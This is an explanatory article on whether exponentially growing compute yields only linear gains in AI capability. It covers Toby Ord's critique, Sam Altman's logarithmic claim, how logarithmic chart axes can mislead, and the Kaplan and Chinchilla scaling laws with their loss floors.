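# Exponentially rising inputs behind linear capability gains in AI scaling

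## The argument and the terms it uses

Since about 2019, the companies that build large language models (AI systems that read and write text) have improved them largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. The models have improved at a steady pace, while the computing power and money used to build them have multiplied every year. Critics consider this a case of steeply diminishing returns and expect progress to slow, but defenders think the gains have been worth the high cost so far.

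Both sides accept the basic figures. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, gives the usual example in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought. Training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ elementary calculations, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each a very noticeable leap over the previous model, and each took about 70 times as much calculation. GPT-4 therefore took about 5,000 times as much as GPT-2. Another leap at the same rate would need about 1.4 × 10²⁷ calculations, and the one after that about 10²⁹.

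### Compute, loss and logarithms

Compute is an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Developers use training compute once, to build a model. They or their customers use inference compute every time the model works on a task. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord likens training to an employee's schooling and inference to the employee's time on the job. Someone with 1,000 minutes to write a client's report, instead of 10, can draft it, criticise the draft and rewrite it, and a language model benefits similarly from extra time. But the employer has to pay for that time again with every report.

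In pretraining, one of the stages of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the right word slightly more likely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this process as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress at this one task as the key to the whole series of advances in AI.

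Loss is the score on that task, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the natural logarithm of this probability with the minus sign dropped. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The model's pretraining loss is the average over a long text it has not seen.

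Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program checks each answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. A company can therefore make a model much more useful without changing its pretraining loss.

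An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so $100 and $100,000 are three orders of magnitude apart. A base-ten logarithm counts these factors of ten. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3, so each multiplication by ten adds 1 to the logarithm. A 70-fold step between GPT models adds about 1.85.

### One logarithm, two morals

A month after Ord's essay, OpenAI's chief executive published a short post on the economics of AI. Sam Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, begins with the claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly means training compute, data and inference compute. As a formula, with *I* for intelligence, *R* for resources and *k* for some constant:

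*I* ≈ *k* log *R*

Multiply *R* by 70 and *I* rises by *k* log 70, whatever *R* was to start with. Now solve for *R*:

*R* ≈ 10^(*I*/*k*)

Resources grow exponentially as intelligence grows by equal steps. Ord inverts the relationship in the same way in his essay, for a model's accuracy on competition mathematics, and both men are describing the same curve.

Altman finds the curve encouraging because a developer can apparently spend any amount of money and get continuous, predictable gains. He adds that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months and that the value of extra intelligence rises much faster than intelligence itself, and he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Ord finds the curve alarming. He writes that in computer science, exponential resources for linear gains usually mean that a problem is intractable, at least with the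 method in use. Brute force, in which a program tries every possible solution in turn, behaves this way. He reads the scaling laws (the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its compute, data and size) as proof of "poor but predictable scaling".

The formula alone is not enough to choose between Altman's view and Ord's. It is also less precise than it looks, because Altman gives no unit for intelligence. The published scaling laws describe loss, which falls as a power of compute with a very small exponent rather than logarithmically. Altman and Ord differ in what they compare the curve with. Altman uses prices and economic value, as one might expect from the head of a company that needs the investment, while Ord uses other algorithms. Ord concedes that the early champions of scaling saw that a large company could still afford the costs if they rose thousands of times over, and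 that the result might be a technology able to replace more than half of human labour. He also allows that financial returns could scale well even if every technical measure of quality scales badly.

### The premises and the replies to them

Set out in steps, the critics' argument runs:

1. Equal gains in capability need multiplied inputs.
2. This is an inefficient way to make progress.
3. Inputs cannot go on multiplying for ever.
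4. Nothing else will make up the difference.

Therefore progress will slow.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4 and does not need premise 2. Inefficiency matters to a different criticism, that something is wrong with the method. It also matters indirectly to premise 3, because it affects how long anyone will keep paying. In much of the dispute, people reply to one premise as if they were answering another.

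Hardly anyone rejects premise 1 outright. The objection to it is that whether two gains are "equal" depends on the scale used to measure them. A series of models that improves by equal steps on one scale can double at each step on another, such as the length of the tasks the models complete.

Altman's appeal to economic value is an objection to premise 2, as is a point in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's notes on the forum LessWrong. The writer accepts that a logarithmic return on thinking time probably limits widespread use, but suggests there may be thresholds. If a single $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot, its cost per unit of "intelligence" doesn't matter. The writer is not sure whether such thresholds exist. Critics have a fair answer for ordinary work. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, an essay on the Effective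 Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical system that beats human experts on technical tasks but costs $1 billion for a day's worth of them, and argues that it could not set off an explosion in capabilities.

The disagreement over premise 3 is only about when the growth in training compute will end, since nobody argues that it will continue forever. *The Scaling Paradox* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 70-fold increase takes about three years. Ord lists electricity, chip manufacture and the supply of training data among the possible limits on this growth, and defenders answer that the end is some way off.

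Premise 4 is the most important to the argument and the most disputed. One objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate Ord uses. He answers that this only shrinks the constant in front of the curve, and that each step still requires the same multiple of the previous step's compute. That is correct, but a constant that shrinks threefold every year would by itself cover a 70-fold step in about four years, with no growth in physical compute. Ord's answer therefore counters the claim that algorithms have fixed the poor scaling, but it is much weaker support for premise 4 unless the algorithmic gains themselves depend on growing compute.

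The other main reply is that developers keep finding new things to scale. Ord said in his 80,000 Hours interview that GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute of GPT-4 and disappointed OpenAI, which presented it quietly and soon announced its retirement. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, granted that those who had said pretraining was hitting a wall were very likely right, but said that pessimists about AI progress as a whole had probably been wrong on balance, because companies had found other inputs to scale.

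Later measurements support Wiblin's claim. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At a fixed pretraining loss, scores rose over time 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. This means roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov does not know whether the figure applies to the leading closed models.

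These results count against premise 4 as a description of the past few years. They are weaker evidence about the future, because reinforcement learning and inference also consume compute. Ord's own position is milder than the argument. In a forum exchange, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he accepts that new forms of scaling may always arrive in time, making the long-run trend a stack of S-shaped curves, but he doesn't think anyone should count on it. In February 2026 he guessed that the boost scaling gives AI progress would fall by about half, with a little slowing that year and appreciable slowing from 2027.

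Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found that the slowdown had not yet arrived. Progress on most of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, where a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such tasks. That would be consistent with Ord's argument, in the same forum thread, that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills with checkable answers, so benchmark scores now overstate the models' abilities more than they used to.

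### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People on both sides use this phrase for three different things.

**Shrinking increments.** Each extra unit of input buys less than the one before. The economist Scott Sumner gives a homely case in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* (2024). Someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books knows quite a bit of economics, and after a hundred more would probably not know even twice as much. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, put dollar figures on the same pattern for AI-written computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would reach only about 80%, and a trillion only 90%. (Record pass rates had already beaten those numbers, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing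 models.)

A **shortfall** occurs when results are worse than the fitted law predicts. If the curve puts the next model's loss at 2.00 and the finished model scores 2.10, something has gone wrong beyond the expected flattening. The pseudonymous writer Gwern insists on this sense of "diminishing returns" in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*. In a comment under Sumner's post, he explains that returns in AI have diminished from the start and that developers used the power laws to plan their models, so they already know that returns diminish.

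Sumner was writing in November 2024, amid press reports that OpenAI's next large model had missed its targets. Gwern listed several possible explanations. Training might have failed outright, the model might predict text worse than it should, it might predict text as well as expected but do no better on benchmarks, or the scale-up might have been small. He put the scale-ups from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 100-fold each. A tenfold increase is half of that on a logarithmic scale, so one should expect only a modest improvement from it, and a model that disappoints can still fit the scaling curve exactly.

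In a **plateau**, results stop improving. This is usually what people mean by "hitting a wall", and for a while OpenAI's pretraining looked rather like it. In November 2026 the company published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little the loss differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Ord has raised the worry that the shape of this curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he grants that the sample of code is small.

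The scaling laws predict only that improvements get smaller as inputs grow. A power law never goes completely flat, even when it approaches a floor, so premise 1 gives no reason to predict a wall. A model that falls short of the curve departs from the scaling laws and is evidence of a separate problem.

OpenAI's flat years may not have been a plateau in returns. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. If gw is right, the input barely grew while the loss stayed flat, so the flat stretch is almost no evidence of what more input would have achieved. The published chart can't confirm or rule out this explanation because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka takes the chart as good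 evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but would still like to see the same points plotted against training compute.

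## What a straight line on a logarithmic chart says

Raschka's wish to see OpenAI's losses plotted against compute is reasonable. Progress can look completely different when plotted against compute instead of time, even if both charts are accurate. Most charts in this dispute also have at least one logarithmic axis, and the meaning of a straight line depends on which axes are logarithmic.

Each step along an ordinary axis adds the same amount (0, 10, 20, 30), while each step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000).

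### Three charts and their straight lines

If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, a straight line means exponential growth, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal interval. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, describes how Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. The vertical axis was in powers of two, as EEJournal points out, so each step up was a doubling. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore put the most economical chip of the day at about 50 components and predicted 65,000 within ten years, at a doubling a year. A reader could conclude from his chart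 that the count had grown by a steady percentage, but not what each doubling had cost, because the horizontal axis showed dates rather than spending.

When only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means logarithmic returns, where multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount to the output. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, has two such charts. The vertical axis is the share of problems that o1 solved in one attempt on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The horizontal axis is training compute on the left chart and inference compute on the right. The dots on both charts rise in roughly straight lines, and according to the caption, performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute. So within the range tested, each equal multiple of compute added about the same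 number of percentage points.

When both axes are logarithmic, a straight line means a power law: multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. The standard case is the set of loss charts by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss *L* falls with training compute *C* roughly as

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−0.05)

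where *A* is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *L* = log *A* − 0.05 log *C*, which is the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89.

The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, though Kaplan and colleagues added that it must flatten before loss reaches zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the law for excess loss, the part of the loss above its floor, and notes that the slope can differ between experimental regimes. It recommends treating the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. A straight line on a log-log chart is therefore good evidence within the range it covers but weaker evidence beyond it.

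### One set of numbers on different axes

Suppose a company releases one model a year, each with ten times the training compute of the last. These figures are invented, except for the exponent of 0.05 used in the loss column, which comes from the 2020 paper.

| Year | Compute | Test score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 3.18 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50 | 2.83 |
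| 4 | 10,000 | 60 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 70 | 2.25 |

Compute plotted against year is a straight line if the vertical axis is logarithmic. Score plotted against compute is a straight line if the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and loss plotted against compute is a straight line if both axes are. The company's progress looks steady on all three charts.

The same numbers can also be drawn on plain axes, on a chart 10 centimetres wide and high. Compute against year looks very steep, with the first four models within a millimetre of the bottom, the fifth one centimetre up, and the sixth at the top. Score against compute looks flat. The first four models are within a millimetre of the left edge and the fifth is one centimetre in, so the score climbs from 20 to 60 in the first centimetre and gains only 10 more points over the other nine. Loss against compute drops from 4.00 to 2.52 in the first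 centimetre and by only 0.27 over the rest. Score against year is a straight line, with a gain of 10 points a year.

Logarithmic returns are also hard to distinguish by eye from a power law with a small exponent. The losses in the table fall in steps of 0.43, 0.39, 0.35, 0.31 and 0.27, which form a gentle curve when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic. With noisy data or a narrower range of compute, a reader could easily mistake that curve for a straight line.

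### Steady progress from collapsing returns

A little calculus shows why the score can rise steadily while each unit of compute buys less and less. Let *K* be a model's capability score and suppose returns are logarithmic, as in Altman's formula:

*K* = *a* + *b* ln *C*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *a* sets the height of the line and *b* its slope. Suppose also that compute grows exponentially over time *t*, from a starting level *C*₀ and at a rate *g*:

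*C* = *C*₀e^(*gt*)

The logarithm of *C* is then ln *C*₀ + *gt*. Putting this into the first equation gives

*K* = *a* + *b* ln *C*₀ + *bgt*

Only the last term changes with time, so capability rises by *bg* every year. The marginal return, meaning the gain per extra unit of compute, is the derivative of *K* with respect to *C*. This is *b*/*C*, so it halves when compute doubles. But the company adds compute at a rate of *gC* a year, which doubles at the same time, so the two changes cancel and the yearly gain remains *b*/*C* × *gC* = *bg*.

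In the invented example, *b* is 4.34 and *g* is 2.30, which gives the 10 points a year. The marginal return is 4.3 points per unit of compute at the first model and 0.000043 at the sixth. The first 10-point gain took 9 extra units and the last took 90,000. The company makes steady progress each year even as its returns on compute collapse. Ord describes AI as a whole the same way in *The Scaling Paradox*, writing that progress is impressive as a function of time even if it is not impressive as a function of resources.

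If loss follows a power law in compute, exponential growth in compute lowers loss by the same percentage each year rather than by the same amount. With an exponent of 0.05 and compute growing fourfold a year, loss falls by about 7% a year, so the absolute improvements shrink slowly even if compute keeps growing at that rate.

The yearly gain is the slope against log compute multiplied by *g*, the growth rate of compute, and a chart with dates along the bottom shows only the product. A company with half the slope could keep up the same pace if its compute grew at twice the rate. If *g* halves and the slope stays the same, progress continues at half the pace.

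The recent bend in OpenAI's losses illustrates this difficulty. If gw's explanation is right, the resumed scale-up raised *g* while the stored-up research improved what OpenAI got from a given amount of compute. Both changes would steepen the line over time, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

### The charge that these charts mislead

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord coined the term "log-x chart" for a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis and a plain vertical one. The technical name is "linear-log", and the more familiar kind, with the axes reversed, is "log-linear". Ord considers these names useless unless everyone memorises the order of the axes. He objects that a log-x chart overstates progress because its horizontal axis hides a steep rise in costs, whereas Moore's kind of chart understates progress by making exponential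 growth look linear.

The point about the visual effect is right, but the comparison with Moore's law can also mislead, because Moore plotted components against time, while OpenAI plotted accuracy against compute. AI training compute plotted by year would look much like Moore's chart. Testing whether chips gave better returns than AI would require plotting chip progress against the money and effort that went into it.

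A more serious defect of the o1 charts is that their horizontal axes have no numbers. Suppose a score rises 40 points over four equal steps. If each step is a doubling, the gain took 16 times the compute, and if each is a factor of ten, it took 10,000 times. The straight line looks the same in both cases. It also isn't obvious what the training axis measures. Epoch AI infers in *How far can reasoning models scale* that it measures compute for reasoning training alone, because if it measured total training compute, OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 with their pretraining mostly unfinished.

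OpenAI published a few figures that give some idea of how much extra compute a higher score takes. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. So 64 times as many attempts added 9 percentage points. The method of choosing an answer changed each time, so the three results don't lie on one curve.

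Ord also objects to comparing models whose ranges of compute don't overlap, as with the results for o1 and its successor o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Suppose model A scores 50 with 10 units of compute and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase, while model B scores 70 with 1,000 units. Model A would also have reached 70 with 1,000 units, so the results are evidence of a larger compute budget but not of progress between the models. A reader of a log-x chart will probably still conclude that B is better, because B appears well above A and only a little to the right.

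A straight line also doesn't show that a method is any good. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper Ord cites, had models attempt each problem up to thousands of times and counted the best answer. This is brute force, yet the results still looked fairly straight on log-x charts between scores of about 20% and 80%. Outside that range the line has to bend, because no score can exceed 100%, and the full curve is S-shaped. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, because OpenAI took so long to develop it, but he says the published chart provides little evidence of this.

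Ord is right to read a straight line as logarithmic returns where the axis has numbers. He later plotted scores on difficult mathematics problems for Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 against the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it produced, and found the same pattern.

Log-log charts can mislead in a similar way. Ord notes in *The Scaling Paradox* that the plotting software stretched each line in the 2020 paper from one corner of the frame to the other, so the apparent slope means nothing. The numbers on the axes show that cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. If a factor of ten took up the same distance on both axes, the line for compute would fall one centimetre for every 20 centimetres across and would look almost flat.

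Two years earlier, Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, had made a different complaint about the same kind of axis. He was criticizing a paper on "emergence", the sudden appearance in large language models of abilities that smaller ones lack. Its charts showed accuracy staying flat as models grew and then rising sharply. In Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story*, Smith invented a model whose accuracy is 25 + 0.3*X*, where *X* is its number of parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in billions. On plain axes, this is a straight line with no threshold. At 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters it gives 25.3%, 28% and 55%, so on a log-x chart the line looks nearly flat and then rises steeply.

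Readers objected that his formula eventually gives accuracies above 100%. In Mind Matters' *An Illusion of Emergence, Part 2* (2023), he replaced it with a curve that has diminishing returns throughout, and this too appeared to rise sharply somewhere past 10 billion parameters. He still called both ways of drawing the curve sensible. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters probably helps more than going from 1,000 to 1,001 billion, but less than going from 1,000 to 2,000 billion.

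Smith and Ord describe the same distortion. A logarithmic horizontal axis compresses the right-hand side of a chart, so every rising curve looks steeper towards the end than it would on a linear axis. Constant returns appear to accelerate, and logarithmic returns appear constant. Even a curve that bends upward on such a chart may have diminishing returns.

### The case for a logarithmic axis

Smith showed that a smooth relationship could produce charts like those in the emergence paper, not that it had done so, and he said he did not know which model was right. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, who co-wrote the emergence paper, replied directly by redrawing one of that paper's charts on a plain axis. The chart was harder to read but still showed a jump between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Smith's formula would produce a rise of less than 2 points between those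 sizes, so at least in this case, the axis did not cause the jump.

Wei's main argument for a logarithmic axis is that developers scale models up by multiples. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, each roughly eight times the size of the one before, so a logarithmic axis spaces them evenly. The argument is even stronger for training compute. On a linear axis 10 centimetres long with GPT-4 at the right-hand end, GPT-3 is 1.5 millimetres from the left end and GPT-2 is 0.02 millimetres from it, less than the width of a hair. Such a chart would show clearly how much more compute GPT-4 used, but nobody could use it to check whether the earlier models fitted a trend.

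A log-x chart is also practical for a company that plans to quadruple its compute, which can read the expected gain from the next quadrupling straight off the chart if the axes have numbers. A linear axis is better for a customer deciding whether more thinking time is worth the extra dollars. *Misinformed by Visualization* (2022), a study of misleading charts, lists both "log scale" and "linear scale on exponential data" among the design problems it found, and calls them two sides of the same coin. Ord accepts that log-x charts are sometimes necessary when an output is extremely insensitive to its input. The objection to the log axis itself is therefore weak. The objections to missing numbers and to comparing models tested at different budgets are much stronger, and a developer could fix both problems while keeping the log scale.

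### Comparing two lines on a log-x chart

When two models' compute ranges overlap, the difference between their lines shows what kind of progress the developer has made. Ord distinguishes a line that has moved to the left from one that is steeper or levels off at a higher score. A leftward move means the new model reaches each score with a fixed fraction of the compute the old one needed. Better algorithms have this effect if, as Ord argues, they only shrink the constant factor in the compute needed. In the formula above, cutting that compute to a third raises *a* by *b* ln 3 and leaves *b* unchanged.

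A steeper line means a larger *b*, so each further multiplication of compute improves performance more. In Ord's example, a simple game-playing program examines every sequence of moves to a certain depth, while alpha-beta pruning skips those that cannot affect the choice. The compute required still rises exponentially with depth, but at best the exponent is half as large, which doubles the slope on a log-x chart. A higher ceiling would also be a real improvement. If the old method levels off at 40% and a new one at 80%, the new one can do things that the old one could not do with any amount of compute.

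Ord would like developers to plot brute force and human performance on the same axes. His example is a 2024 METR chart that plots scores on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human experts' line rose more steeply than the lines for the AI systems of the day. Such comparisons still depend on the vertical scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that the shape of a curve means little when the scores have no natural unit.

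## How much compute a fall in training loss costs

Under Premise 1, equal gains require multiplying the inputs, but the premise doesn't specify by how much. Estimates of the increase in compute needed to halve pretraining loss range from about 50-fold to about a million-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year, the smallest increase would take about three years and the largest about ten. The estimates differ mostly because people halve different quantities.

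### The 2020 law and the 20th power

The million-fold figure comes from the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. With their exponent of −0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times as much compute.

In his Forethought essay, Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th power, and the model size as the 13th. He notes that computer scientists rarely encounter powers higher than 3 in practice.

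His arithmetic is right, but a small change in the exponent changes the answer a lot. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.057 in their training runs, and 0.050 after correcting for an inefficient batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights). They recommended using the corrected figure for predictions. With the uncorrected figure, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute.

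A more serious problem is that the trend has to flatten eventually, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Kaplan and colleagues also found that their laws conflict at large scale, where the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. The two predictions cross at a loss of about 1.7 and roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, though they thought the compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, and GPT-4 used about 20 times that much compute. Ord's 20th power is therefore a fair summary of the small models of 2020, but a poor guide to how much compute the next halving would take today.

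### The 2022 law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
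- *E* is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor that knew the true probability of every next token.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. *A* sets how large this term is, and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss due to limited training text, with *B* and β in the same roles.

The sum of the last two terms is the excess loss. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

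Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore train on less text. To find the best split, replace *D* with *C*/6*N* and set the derivative of the loss with respect to *N* to zero. This gives

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

At the best split, then, the two parts of the excess loss stay in a fixed proportion, and halving the excess means halving both. Halving the model-size part takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving the data part takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute rises by the product of the two, which is 2^(1/α + 1/β). Since 1/α + 1/β equals (α + β)/αβ, the excess loss follows

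*L* − *E* = *K* × *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

where *K* is a constant. With the published values, halving the excess takes a model 7.7 times as large and 11.9 times as much text, or about 91 times the compute.

This is probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 usable data points from the colours of a chart in the 2022 paper and refitted the same formula. Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, and the law is usually named after it. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as its authors confirmed, and the paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which noticeably distorted the predictions. The original fit implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit implies about 20, which matches the paper's other two methods and the ratio used for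 Chinchilla itself.

| Fit | *E* | α | β | Compute exponent | Compute to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 91× |
| The same fit, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49× |
| The same, with five outliers included | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.196 | 35× |

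As the last row shows, five unusual training runs out of 245 are enough to change the answer from 49 to 35. The fitting procedure also searches from a grid of starting values that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes as entirely heuristic. The formula is better at describing its own data than at forecasting, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's forecasts got worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widened. The data probably don't support an estimate more precise than "somewhere between 35 and 90".

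Better learning methods could lower the multiple of compute needed to halve the excess loss. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the exponents for model size and training data are both below one half, the value that simple theory suggests for each, and urge future researchers to raise them. If both reached one half, halving the excess would take 16 times the compute.

### Why the floor matters so much

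The excess loss is now a small part of the total. This table gives the re-fitted law's predictions for a model with the best split between size and data. The last column gives the local power in Ord's sense, where a value of 19 means raising 1/loss by 1% takes about 19% more compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Excess loss | Power of 1/loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.74 | 19 |
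| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 | 37 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.14 | 77 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.06 | 168 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the excess. The total loss falls by 16%, then 8%, then 4%, because most of it is the floor, which no amount of compute can remove. (The bottom two rows lie beyond the runs behind the fit.)

In the top row, the 2022 law gives almost exactly Ord's 20th power, because the 2020 and 2022 laws largely describe the same behaviour. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) generated artificial losses from the 2022 law for models as small as those of 2020, counted compute the way the 2020 paper did, and fitted a curve without a floor. This roughly recovered the 2020 exponent. A survey of published exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies get about 0.05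 when they leave the floor out. The exponent of 0.05 is therefore an average over a curve that is bending towards a floor.

Ord says that the 2022 law makes things worse, if anything, because the paper's curve of loss against compute bends on a log-log chart. He is right about total loss, because the power in the table keeps climbing, 1/loss can never exceed 0.55, and no amount of compute can halve a loss already below 3.63. But the same law is a plain power law for excess loss, and compute grows as roughly the sixth power of improvement at every scale.

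### Whether 1/loss is a fair measure of accuracy

Kaplan and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that counts against Ord's measure. Adding random tokens to the text would raise every model's loss by a constant. If the constant is 3, a model whose loss had fallen from 6 to 3 would now show a fall from 9 to 6. Its "accuracy" would rise by half instead of doubling, although it would predict the real text as well as before. The natural unpredictability of language has the same effect as the added noise. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the loss's distance from the noise floor would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in this distance might mean a large improvement in quality.

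Loss is also a logarithm, so its reciprocal is an odd measure of accuracy. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 0.25% to 5%, a factor of 20, which Ord counts as a doubling of accuracy.

Excess loss is uncertain because nobody can observe the floor, *E*, directly. The two main estimates of *E* differ by 0.12, nearly as much as the whole excess in the 10²⁴ row, so nobody knows with any confidence how close today's models are to the floor. Halvings near the floor are also small in absolute terms. Halving the excess from 0.14 to 0.07 raises the typical probability of the correct token by only about 7%, and whether such a gain matters depends on how loss relates to capability. Still, excess loss is the better measure of how fast a method learns, because it excludes the loss that no method could remove.

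### Power laws and exponential costs

For training loss, the evidence fits a power law better than the exponential rise in compute that people on both sides often describe. Suppose quality is defined as 1 divided by the excess loss, and going from a quality of 1 to 2 takes 50 times the compute. Under a power law, every further doubling of quality multiplies the compute by 50 again, so reaching 8 takes 125,000 times the original compute. If compute rose exponentially with quality, every addition of 1 would multiply it by 50. Reaching 4 would then take 125,000 times the original compute, and reaching 8 would take about 780 billion times.

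The measurements favour the power law. With the re-fitted values, the errors of the 2022 formula cluster tightly around zero, apart from the five outliers, which were trained on very little text for their size. Ord also grants that a power law is better than an exponential, but he considers a 20th power nearly as hopeless. A sixth power is still very steep by the standards of computer science, but each halving of the excess loss multiplies the compute required by the same factor.

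### Arguments that the exponents are unsustainable

Some critics go further than Ord and argue that the exponents make continued scaling unsustainable. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, a method that estimates a quantity by random sampling. Cutting the error of such a simulation tenfold takes 100 times the computation, which scientists already consider demanding. For a language model with an exponent of 0.1, which Coveney and Succi call generous, the same reduction takes 10¹⁰ times the computation, and with the 2020 exponent for compute it takes 10²⁰ times. They conclude that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science.

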